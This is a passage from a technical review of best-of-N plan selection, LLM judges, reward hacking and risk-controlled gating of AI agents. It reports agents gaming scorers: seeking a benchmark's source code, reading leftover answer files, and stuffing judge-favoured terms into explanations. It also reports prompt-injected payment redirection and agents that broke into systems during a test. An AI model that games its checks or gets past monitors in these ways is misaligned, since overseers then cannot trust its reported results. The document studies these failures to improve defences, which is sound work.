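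More candidates can also hurt outside code. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B answer school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark and used the OASST reward model to choose among the answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Gui and colleagues found no reliable fall on GSM8K with up to 256 candidates. Both studies used the same small reward model from the Skywork family, but only Yu and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall with it. They also used a different model to write the answers and tested more candidates, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

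### Choosing one action at a time

Agents seldom draft hundreds of whole plans. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested choosing single actions instead. At every turn, one model drafts four or eight possible actions, and a stronger model picks one without giving numeric scores. Only the chosen action runs, so this also works on a live machine.

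They ran two agents four times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and averaged the results over two selectors:

| Agent's model | No selection | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Selection helped both agents and cut the number of turns by 40% to 50%. In one task, the agent had to split data into folders with at most 30 entries each. Two drafts proposed a script, and the selector rejected the one that would have put 30 folders and an extra file in the same place, one over the limit. Three of the four runs without selection failed because they put 330 items in one folder.

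The small fall for K2-Horizon between four and eight candidates is weak evidence of overoptimization, because it amounts to only nine runs out of 712 and more runs hit the eight-hour time limit as drafting and choosing took longer. Runs with selection also used 3.6 to 8.7 times the tokens of an ordinary run. Kimi-K3, one of the selectors, had a success rate of about 88% on the same benchmark in public tests with a different agent program. An operator who can call Kimi-K3 at every turn might do better to have it do the task itself.

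Picking whichever action seems to make the most progress could favour shortcuts, so Bhandari and colleagues had another model examine all 2,300 attempts that passed. It classified 17 as reward hacking, meaning the agent passed by exploiting the test or copying the answer. Four of these came from runs without selection, a rate of 0.9%, compared with 0.7% for runs with selection. Fewer cases occurred at N = 8 than at N = 4.

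One case does show how the selector can cause the problem. On an ambiguous task, the selector picked an action that looked for the benchmark's source code. It then kept picking actions that brought the agent closer to the reference solution. When a run contains more than 30 choices, a weak preference for shortcuts has many chances to affect the selector's picks.

The judge checked only passing attempts. It was also a version of one of the selectors, so it may have missed the same shortcuts as that selector. It didn't check for damage, so an agent that solved the task but deleted an unrelated folder could still count as legitimate. The result is reassuring about cheating on these tests with eight candidates or fewer, but it doesn't show whether selection favours plans like plan A.

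### Limiting the number of candidates

The simplest way to reduce selection pressure is to draft fewer plans. This limits the risk of disaster however bad the scorer is, because the agent can't choose a disastrous plan unless it has drafted one. If one draft in 1,000 is disastrous, the agent will choose a disastrous plan at most 1% of the time with ten candidates and at most 10% with a hundred.

Gui and colleagues tested a rule for setting the cap. They used half the questions to check whether the top four of 32 answers were worse than average. If so, they found the best N on that half and applied it to the other half. Otherwise they kept all 32. The cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the six failing pairs and by 0.9 points over all 65.

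A cap also reduces the amount of drafting and scoring. To set one, the builder needs outcomes for at least as many candidates per task as the agent might use. If the scorer works, a low cap gives up some of its benefit. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Dubois and colleagues (2023) in which best-of-N selection got worse beyond 16 candidates when 25% of the scorer's training labels were wrong. The right cap for another scorer could be much lower or higher, such as 2 or 200.

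### Choosing at random among good plans

Soft selection keeps all the candidates but doesn't always choose the one with the highest score. In the version Gui and colleagues tested, the agent picks a plan at random with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the plan's rank. When λ is 0, every plan is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the method is the same as best-of-N. On the six failing pairs, soft selection gained 9.2 points, as much as the cap. The agent still has to draft every candidate, and the builder still needs outcomes to choose λ.

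Quantilization picks a plan at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%. Like the cap, it has a guarantee: when the set of drafts is large, an agent that picks from the top 10% can't choose any kind of plan more than ten times as often as it drafts that kind. Gui and colleagues don't include quantilization in their comparison, but the formula for V(N) makes it easy to compare with the other rules. The first column uses the invented scorer with the bad top 1%. The second uses a scorer whose success rate rises evenly from 0 at the lowest rank to 1 at the highest.

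| Rule | Bad top 1% | Evenly rising |
|---|---|---|
| One plan at random | 0.595 | 0.500 |
| Best of 5 | 0.669 | 0.833 |
| Best of 64 | 0.463 | 0.985 |
| Soft selection, λ = 4 | 0.656 | 0.769 |
| Random among the top 10% | 0.650 | 0.950 |
| Random among the top half | 0.690 | 0.750 |

The last three rows assume a large set of drafts. Choosing among the top half works best with the faulty scorer but gives up a lot with the good one. The top 10% is a reasonable compromise here, but the top 1% would contain only the bad plans. The builder has to guess or measure how large the faulty region is.

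Random choice can also be dangerous when the set contains a plan that nobody should run. If plans B, C and A have ranks of 1, 0.5 and 0, from highest score to lowest, soft selection with λ at 2 runs B 67% of the time, C 24% and A 9%. The agent would therefore run plan A, which deletes files without a copy, about once in eleven tasks. Any hard safety checks have to remove such plans before the random choice.

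### Penalising unusual plans

Pessimism lowers the score of a plan when the scorer is likely to be wrong about it. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When an answer is unusual, the prediction is poor, and the size of the error becomes the penalty:

cautious score = score − β × prediction error

The extra calculation costs about as much as the scoring itself, and training the network requires no labelled outcomes. On GSM8K it worked well:

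| Accuracy on GSM8K | Peak | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |

Accuracy still fell slightly after its peak, so the penalty reduced the problem without removing it. The penalty alone did better than the reward model alone, and on the two other benchmarks it did better than the two combined. Much of the benefit may come from preferring ordinary answers. That makes sense when a model usually gets a question right, but like agreement between drafts, it favours common mistakes over rare good ideas such as plan C.

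The penalty's weight also matters. In a GSM8K test that mixed the two signals, accuracy with 512 candidates was 72.5% at a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% at 0.8. A builder would need labelled outcomes to tell which weight works better.

A related method subtracts β × ln(1/p) from each plan's score, where p is the probability that the agent's model gives to that plan. Ichihara and colleagues explain why this helps for a version of the method that chooses at random, where the penalty is equivalent to preparing for the worst error within a certain set. That set allows a plan with a probability of 50% to be overrated by up to 0.69β, and one with a probability of 0.1% by up to 6.9β. The guarantee therefore covers large errors on rare plans, but not on plans the agent drafts often, such as deleting the oldest files first. The penalty also tends to favour short plans, as any score based on a whole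 plan's probability does.

### Using several scorers

An ensemble combines several scorers, for example by taking their average. If their errors are independent, averaging four scorers halves the standard deviation of the error. In the example with ten equal plans, the top score then averages 0.68 instead of 0.75. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it averages 0.72, so using four scorers removes only about a fifth of the overestimate. Taking the lowest of the four scores means a bad plan scores well only if every scorer overrates it, but a single mistaken low score can then rule out a good plan.

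Gui and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues (2023) in which ensembles reduced some forms of overoptimization. They also cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) whose title states that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Four judges built on the same language model are likely to share many errors. For plan B, adding a simulator that lists the lost files would probably help more than adding a second judge, because the simulator and the first judge would be wrong for different reasons.

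## When plans are shaped to score well

In best-of-N selection, the scorer's errors affect which draft is chosen but not what the agent drafts. When the agent learns from its scores, or someone rewrites its instructions to raise them, the drafts themselves shift towards whatever the scorer overrates.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits an LLM judge's score into three parts:

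score = true value + bias + noise

The noise is chance error. The bias comes from features the judge favours regardless of a plan's true value, such as a confident tone. Gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when optimisation increases the average bias. Suppose the judge adds 0.10 to the score of any plan that mentions a "verified backup". If one draft in ten mentions one, the average bias is 0.01. If the planner learns to mention one every time, even for servers that have no backup, the average bias rises to 0.10.

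### Training the planner on its score

The clearest measurements come from single-answer tasks. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the language model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics questions and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made answers like those the model accepted more likely and answers like those it rejected less likely. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones, but did not use the results in training.

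The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control test that rewarded correct answers instead, the same training raised accuracy by three percentage points and didn't change how much the judge overestimated it. So the inflation was caused by using the judge's verdicts as the reward, rather than by the training method.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without written reasoning. This matters because the possible overestimate depends on how often the model is wrong:

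pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. When the model could reason in writing and got 84% right before training, the gap after training was only 9 points. For plans, a judge can overstate a 90% success rate by at most 10 points, but a 20% success rate by up to 80 points. An agent can therefore inflate its score the most on hard tasks.

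### Redrafting until a plan passes

An agent can also adapt without any training, by revising a rejected plan until the scorer accepts it. Suppose every draft for a task is bad, and a bad draft passes 5% of the time. If the scorer's errors are independent, at least one of ten drafts passes with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Other kinds of error give very different figures:

| How bad drafts pass | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries |
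|---|---|---|---|
| By chance, 5% each time | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| All drafts pass on 5% of tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half the drafts pass on 10% of tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| The chance rises by 5 points after each rejection | 5% | 27% | 97% |

In the second and third rows, the scorer makes the same errors on different drafts for the same task, so extra tries add little. But the scorer has blind spots on the tasks where bad drafts pass, and scoring those drafts again won't reveal the fault. In the last row, the planner adapts, since every rejection gives it information about what the scorer accepts.

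Scorers can also share errors. If a plan must also pass a second scorer with the same 5% error rate, the 40% drops to 2.5% when the two scorers' errors are independent, but stays at 40% when both make the same errors.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system with this kind of loop. One language model drafts changes to an agent's instructions, and another, the reviewer, accepts or rejects them. The drafting model receives the reviewer's objections and gets at most three attempts. Wahi set this cap partly to save money and partly because a draft accepted on the third attempt may just be better at satisfying the reviewer.

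Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of them before tests showed that they made the agent worse. One cut the agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These changes were edits to instructions rather than plans, but in both cases the reviewer has to guess the text's effect from reading it.

Redrafting can still help, as it did with the *RubricRefine* programs, where the checklist identified faults that the agent could fix. If a rejection gives only a low score, the planner has to guess which wording will raise it.

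### Telling the planner the criteria

A planner with information about the criteria can meet them or just appear to. In one of Wahi's suites of contract reviews, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each fault with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain terms. A program that rewrote the agent's instructions detected this and told the agent to begin every explanation with a preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faults. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because no suite has a number of cases that could produce both percentages, so the judge probably assessed different numbers of explanations before and after.

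A criterion is safer to reveal when it is hard to satisfy without doing the work. If plan B gets credit for including the sentence "check that the archive has 200 GB free", the planner can add that sentence to every plan. If the scorer checks the archive itself, the sentence gets credit only when the space is there.

In the extreme case, the planner has the expected answers. Some agents in the same report could read them in files left over from earlier tests, and these agents passed all 47 cases in one suite. In a workspace without those files, the agent passed 68.1%.

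### What LLM judges overrate

An agent can only exploit weaknesses that the judge has, so the size of those weaknesses matters. One is that style can sway the judge. Wahi compared a judge's ratings of program code with experts' on a scale of 1 to 5. One service never released its memory and would crash under heavy use. The judge praised its conventional naming and rated its robustness 4, while an expert rated it 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a package that hid every error it encountered, calling this defensive programming. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often judges make such errors.

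A judge's rating also depends on whether it writes its reasons before or after the score. Putting the reasons first raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%, or from 23 to 28 of 54 code directories. Four earlier attempts to improve the wording of the criteria had not helped. But only 15 of the reference ratings came from people, and the rest came from a model adjusted to match those people's ratings.

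When a judge compares two candidates, their order can also affect the verdict. Wang and colleagues cancel this effect by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, so a judge that always prefers the first candidate would be right exactly half the time. A builder can measure the effect by counting how often swapping the plans changes the verdict.

Judges often favour long answers, but a length limit would not have caught the wrong answers that passed after Zhou's training, because they were shorter on average than those that had passed before.

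The evidence here that judges prefer their own output is weaker. Before training, Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the same answers, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 76%. In the earlier forecasts of software repairs, Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own. A builder can test for this preference by having two models write the same plan and comparing the scores the two versions receive.

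Wang and colleagues also found that judges often fail to penalise a safety violation that follows a series of harmless steps. A plan with nine careful steps and one careless deletion could score too high for the same reason.

People can also manipulate judges deliberately. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found no defence that was best for robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

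### Planning and scoring with related models

If one model writes the plans and also scores them, it can make the same mistake twice. Using a different model for scoring helps less than one might expect. Zhou gave the trained model's answers to judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
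| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, although the model had trained only on its own verdicts. All three judges on the panel accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent. According to Zhou, each judge rates how plausible an answer looks, and training produces answers that look plausible to all of them. More judges of the same kind can't solve this, and training directly against the panel didn't solve it either.

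Having the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was judging reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer was not enough unless it had to commit to one first. A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptances can't exceed its own error rate. Here that rate was about 7%, because the judge could reason in writing and the model under test could not. A judge that solved only 60% of the tasks would have a limit of 40%.

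A judge rarely has one correct plan to compare candidates with. The nearest equivalent is for it to list what a safe clean-up requires, or which files must be kept, before it reads plan B. If the planner missed the payroll files, the judge can still leave them off its list for the same reason.

### Plans that the agent doesn't follow

A planner can also raise its score by writing better-looking plans that have little effect on what the agent does. Oota and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4 as the agent in the simulated household and had an LLM judge rate the quality of the plans from 0 to 3. When a generic executor received the whole plan as text, the plans averaged 2.84, but only 48% of runs succeeded. When the agent tried several plans and kept the best result, the plans averaged 2.53 and 91% of tasks succeeded.

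The second arrangement allows several attempts, so this isn't a fair comparison of plans. But plan quality also predicted success poorly within each arrangement. Across two models and five arrangements, its correlation with success was never above 0.181, so it explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. This may be partly because most plans scored close to the maximum, so their scores varied little.

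If the executor ignores the plan, training the planner on a score for the plan's text can raise that score without changing any actions. The text does influence some agents, though. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by software agents and found that a standard plan helped them solve problems, while a poor plan was worse than none. Reminding the agent of its plan periodically reduced departures from it. When an agent follows its plans closely, the scorer has a better chance of predicting the result, but the agent will also carry out a bad plan more faithfully.

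### Changing weights, selecting outputs and changing prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three general ways to raise a score, each of which changes something different: training changes the model's weights, selection changes which of its outputs are used, and prompting changes its input.

| | Weights | Selection | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Behaviour that was previously too rare to find | Only outputs that the model already produces | Anything the model does under some permitted prompt |
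| Limit on the change in behaviour | Only if training enforces one | ln N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N | None from a limit on length or edits alone |
| Where a shortcut persists | In the model, where it is hard to find | Nowhere, unless someone tunes the selection rule | In readable text that applies to every later task |

The middle row measures change by KL divergence, which is 0 when the output probabilities are the same as before and grows as they move apart. If this divergence is at most d, and the scorer's errors span a range of width M, then the average overestimate can't change by more than

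M × √(d/2)

For a score from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. With three candidates, d is at most 0.43 and the overestimate can change by at most 0.93. With four, the bound is 1.13, which adds no information about a score that starts out right on average, because the overestimate can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore useful mainly for very small changes.

The paper also shows that if method 2 can produce every behaviour that method 1 can, its worst possible overestimate is at least as large. But method 2 may never find the behaviour that causes it, and a larger change to the output probabilities isn't necessarily worse. In the paper's example, three equally likely outputs are all worthless, but the scorer gives the second a 1 and the others 0. Raising the first output's probability to 70%, with the other two at 15% each, reduces the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. A much smaller change,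 raising the second output's probability to 40%, increases the overestimate to 0.40.

The paper's only experiment is an exact calculation with five possible outputs and no language model. Simple formulas stand in for training and for changes to the prompt. One scorer overrates two poor outputs that are rare to begin with, and the other overrates a worthless output that makes up half of the total. The table shows the average true value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

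| | Rare outputs overrated | Common output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weights | peaks at 0.67, ends at 0.40 | ends at 0.09 |
| Selection | peaks at 0.68 with 8 candidates, ends near 0.10 | ends near 0 |
| Prompts | ends at 0.60 | ends at 0.04 |

The prompt formula did well with the first scorer only because its limits kept it away from the rarest output. It gave no protection against an error on a common output. The calculation shows that which method is safest depends on where the scorer's errors are. It can't show which is safest in practice, because the final values depend on how far Wahi pushed each method.

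Real systems often combine the three. A revised prompt can make a shortcut more common, best-of-N selection can then favour it, and training on the selected plans can make it permanent. A builder who tests only the effect of the training may miss where the shortcut came from.

### How gaming shows

To detect gaming, the builder needs to compare the score with something that the planner hasn't adapted to. In this invented example, an agent revises its planning instructions over six rounds and drafts plans for the same set of test servers each time:

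| Round | Average score | Second scorer | Success rate | Score minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 58% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 64% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 63% | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 57% | 0.36 |

The plans improved in the first two rounds, though by less than the score suggested. After that, the score kept rising while the second scorer's ratings and the success rate fell. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also creates a gap between score and actual quality, but that gap stays about the same from round to round if the number of candidates and the kinds of draft don't change. A gap that widens with every revision suggests that the plans are adapting to the scorer.

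*Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs a similar check while training models on open-ended tasks. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. The paper points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it can't explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. The check also counts criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects, which shows where the extra score comes from.

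The check needs a good second scorer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The panel never supplies rewards. Each judge's macro-F1 agreement with medical and science experts was about 80%, similar to the experts' agreement with one another. When the agent can run plans safely, their recorded outcomes are still a better reference than a panel.

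### What the defences miss

A held-out scorer, which the system never uses for training or selection, catches errors specific to the main scorer but misses errors that both share. In Zhou's tests, the Llama and Gemma judges accepted more wrong answers after training even though accuracy hadn't changed, so their agreement with the main judge didn't prove that the answers had improved. The held-out scorer also stops being independent once the builder uses its ratings to choose between versions of the planner.

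New tasks show whether the planner has memorised the old ones, but if the same judge scores them, they won't reveal a phrase that raises its scores on every task. There also have to be many of them. Wahi reports that one revision raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

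A builder should also retest the scorer on plans written after the planner has adapted, because one test on a fixed set isn't enough. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) finds that changing how a judge is used can affect its accuracy and its usefulness differently.

In an outcome audit, someone runs a sample of plans and records what happened. The results don't depend on how a plan reads, but an audit can miss rare harm. If one plan in 100 destroys something, an audit of 50 plans has about a 60% chance of finding no damage. Wrong labels can also make an agent worse. In one of Wahi's systems, a data error marked contracts with missing tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged these contracts, but the optimiser treated the flags as mistakes and deleted the agent's rules about tax.

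An audit can include a few tasks that no honest agent could pass. Wahi discovered by accident that this is useful, when a faulty test case required the agent to report a harmless full stop as a serious violation. The agents that had read the answers passed it, which revealed that they had cheated. An agent that cheats only on some tasks could still go undetected.

Limiting retries gives the planner fewer chances to find a weakness. In the redrafting example, a cap of three drafts lowers the risk from 40% to 14% when errors are independent, and from 97% to 27% when the planner learns from rejections. The cap doesn't help when a blind spot lets a bad first draft pass. It also blocks some good plans. If a good draft passes half the time, one task in eight will run out of attempts. The cap has to apply to the whole task, because an agent that can start a new session after three rejections has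 no limit.

Comparing the plan with the execution catches agents that write one plan and follow another. Oota and colleagues did this with rules that match each planned step to an action. On 100 household runs, the rules' agreement with two human reviewers was only 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.35, so even people find it hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. The comparison also can't detect a bad plan that the agent follows exactly, and it may flag an agent that sensibly stops when the archive turns out to be full. For plan A, a check after the run is too late to save the files, so the agent has to compare each deletion with the approved plan before running it.

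## Setting limits for running, referring or blocking a plan, and checking them in use

Checking each deletion can stop an agent that departs from an approved plan, but someone first has to decide which plans to approve. The right trust score limit for that decision depends on the benefit of a success and the harm from a failure.

### Deriving the limit from costs

Let p be the probability that a plan succeeds, B the benefit if it does, and L the loss if it fails. Running the plan is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and blocking it is worth nothing. Running is therefore the better choice when

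p > L / (L + B)

If a failure costs 19 times as much as a success brings in, so that L = 19B, the limit is 19/20, or 0.95.

The limit works only if scores close to it are accurate. Suppose a plan scores 0.96. If that score is accurate, running the plan yields an average of 0.96B − 0.04 × 19B, a gain of 0.20B. If the true probability of success is only 0.80, the average is 0.80B − 0.20 × 19B, a loss of 3B. Because an inflated score near the limit can lose far more than an accurate one would gain, an operator who doubts the scores should recalibrate them or raise the limit.

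One limit rarely suits every plan, because L and B vary. In the earlier disk example, recovering from a failure takes 200 hours under plan A and 4 hours under plan B. If freeing the space is worth 4 hours, the limit is 200/204, or 0.98, for plan A and 4/8, or 0.50, for plan B. Plan A's 95% success rate is below its limit and plan B's 85% is above its limit, so the gate should block plan A and run plan B.

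Blocking a plan can also do harm, for example if the disk then fills up and stops the server. If we call this harm D, the limit falls to (L − D)/(L + B). With L = 19B and D = 5B, it is 0.70.

The gate can also refer a plan to a person. Suppose a review costs c, and the reviewer approves every good plan and rejects every bad one. Referring is then better than running if (1 − p)L is more than c, and better than blocking if pB is more than c. The table shows the limits for L = 19B and c = 0.1B:

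| Reviewer | Block below | Run above |
|---|---|---|
| None available | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Catches every bad plan | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Catches half of the bad plans | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The gate refers any plan that scores between the limits for blocking and running. If the reviewer is cheap and reliable, it should refer almost every plan. If the reviewer misses half of the bad plans, the gate should block most doubtful plans, because the reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a plan is good. If a review costs more than 0.95B, no plan is worth referring, even to a perfect reviewer.

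### When harmful plans are rare

A gate can be accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose 50 of 10,000 plans are harmful, and a gate catches 95% of the harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 47.5 | 497.5 | 545 |
| Run | 2.5 | 9,452.5 | 9,455 |

Fewer than 9% of the flagged plans are harmful, and two or three harmful plans run anyway.

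Tests can hide this problem because they usually contain far more harm than ordinary work. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its benchmarks, attackers had targeted about 85% to 94% of the fields that set an action's destination, such as a payment account. If 90% of plans were harmful, more than 99% of the same gate's alarms would be correct. An operator should therefore take the catch rate and the false-alarm rate from a test and combine them with the share of harmful plans in their own work.

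Whether 545 alarms are too many depends on how large L is relative to B and how long reviews take. Blocking all the flagged plans gives up 497.5 successes to prevent 47.5 losses, which is worthwhile if L is more than about 10.5B. If a person spends five minutes on each plan, the reviews take about 45 hours, or just under an hour for each harmful plan found. That may be worth the time, but a reviewer who sees ten false alarms for every real one may start approving plans without reading them.

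False alarms also add up over a run when a gate checks each action separately. If the gate wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, and these errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-step runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Risk and coverage

An operator who doesn't know L and B can choose a limit from a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of plans the gate runs, and risk is the share of those plans that fail. To draw the curve, the builder runs a set of scored plans, tries different limits and records both figures for each. This invented example uses 1,000 plans:

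| Limit | Plans above it | Failures among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 3 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 15 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 49 | 70% | 7% |
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |

An operator who can accept one failure in twenty would choose a limit between 0.80 and 0.90 and leave roughly 40% of the plans to people. For comparison, a useless scorer would have a risk of about 20% at every limit, while a perfect one would have no failures until coverage reached 80%.

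The curve shows which scorer is better for a particular purpose, since one may do best at 30% coverage and another at 70%. It doesn't show how often the gate interrupts people or what happens to the plans it rejects. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting safety, helpfulness and interruptions together. The CORA gate is for agents that operate phone apps, where one tap can transfer money or share a private photo.

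The observed risk also depends on chance. An operator who tries many limits and picks one that barely meets the target tends to pick one whose observed risk on those 1,000 plans is lower than its true risk, just as best-of-N selection tends to pick overrated plans.

### Limits with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods correct for this kind of luck. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) explains that conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, and that conformal risk control extends this guarantee to average loss. It also says that ordinary recalibration is weaker, because a low ECE doesn't limit how often a decision will be wrong.

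CORA uses conformal risk control to decide which actions to run. For a plan score, the procedure would be:

1. Collect n plans that played no part in fitting the scorer, and find out which are harmful.
2. For each possible limit, count the harmful plans that would pass the gate. Call this number k.
3. Choose the lowest limit for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the rate of harm the operator will accept.

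With 999 plans and an α of 1%, the gate can let through at most nine harmful plans. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next plan being harmful and passing too. As Rahman and colleagues point out, the smallest rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), since k can't be below zero. A guarantee of 1% therefore requires at least 99 plans.

Feng and colleagues' formula limits harmful actions that run as a share of all proposed actions, including those the gate rejects. They say that an α of 1% means that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but if the gate runs only one action in ten, up to 10% of the actions that run could be harmful. A gate can also meet any target by rejecting everything, an option that *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses when no other limit qualifies. An operator therefore needs to know the coverage as well as the guarantee.

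The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of plan. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), an exact guarantee for each kind of case is generally impossible with a finite sample. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, an agent pays an invoice and hidden text in an email changes the destination account. Most fields in an agent's actions are harmless, so the average failure rate can be low even when the few fields that matter fail often. Destination fields made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit on failures over all fields would allow attackers to change about 8% of destinations. In one of their tests, the overall failure rate was 2.9%, well below the 10% target, but the gate let through every destination that an attacker had changed.

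They solve this by setting a separate limit for each kind of field. With a 1% target, destination failures stayed between 0.0% and 0.3% for all six models. But utility was only 9% to 15%, even though the score in this test had access to the attacker's text, which a real gate wouldn't have. Password and other credential fields were too rare for a separate 1% guarantee, because no model had more than 22 examples to calibrate on. A builder who wants a separate limit for plans that delete files would face the same shortage and might have to group them with other irreversible plans.

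### Why agents' steps break the assumption

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the next case were equally likely to come in any order. Steps in an agent's run don't meet this condition. One wrong turn can lead to twenty risky steps, so 1,000 steps from 50 runs contain much less information than 1,000 separate cases. The gate also changes the agent's later steps. When it blocks a deletion, the agent may try something that never occurred in the calibration runs. Lin and colleagues argue more generally that methods built for independent data don't suit agents that interact with their environment over many steps.

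The builder can avoid the problem within runs by treating a whole task as one case. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* proves that dependence inside a case is harmless if the cases are exchangeable and the same fixed procedure handles each one. The proof is for reasoning problems, but the argument also applies to plan scores. The agent drafts its usual number of plans for a task, picks one and runs it, and the builder records one score and one outcome. The tasks must still resemble those the agent will face in use.

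Limiting the error rate of each step doesn't hold the whole plan to the same limit. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, shows that if each of K steps has an error rate of at most α, the chance of at least one error can be as high as Kα. For ten steps at 1% each, that is 10%. Giving each step a limit of α/K keeps the overall chance of error to at most α, but makes the gate refer many more cases to people. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) also notes that checking each stage separately doesn't settle how to control the risk of the complete procedure.

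If the mix of tasks changes, the builder can give more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common, as Feng and colleagues propose for phone apps. If server clean-ups were 5% of the calibration tasks and are now 20% of the agent's tasks, each clean-up case would count four times as much. This corrects for a change in the mix, but not for a new archive tool that fails in new ways.

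### Asking for changes instead of blocking

A gate that blocks a plan prevents the harm but also loses the useful part of the task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a system called TRIAD that has three possible decisions. Before each action, a model with 9 billion parameters reads the task, the history and the proposed action:

- "Proceed" runs the action.
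- "Update" sends the agent a written explanation of the problem and asks for a new proposal. After three attempts without approval, the action doesn't run.
- "Refuse" ends the task, and is meant for requests that are harmful in themselves.

For plan A, "update" could tell the agent to copy the files before deleting them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested TRIAD on ordinary tasks to which an attacker had added an instruction, either in the request or in a tool's output. The untrained version of the guard model makes a useful comparison because it often refused the whole task:

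| Guard, averaged over four agents | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| Untrained model | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| Trained model | 10.4% | 68.6% |

Training the guard to ask for changes more than doubled the number of completed tasks, but it also let nearly twice as many attacks succeed. For every 100 attacked tasks, about 42 more were completed and 5 more attacks succeeded. By the cost rule, the training is worthwhile only if the loss from a successful attack is less than about 8.5 times the value of a completed task. With L = 19B, the untrained guard would be better on these tests.

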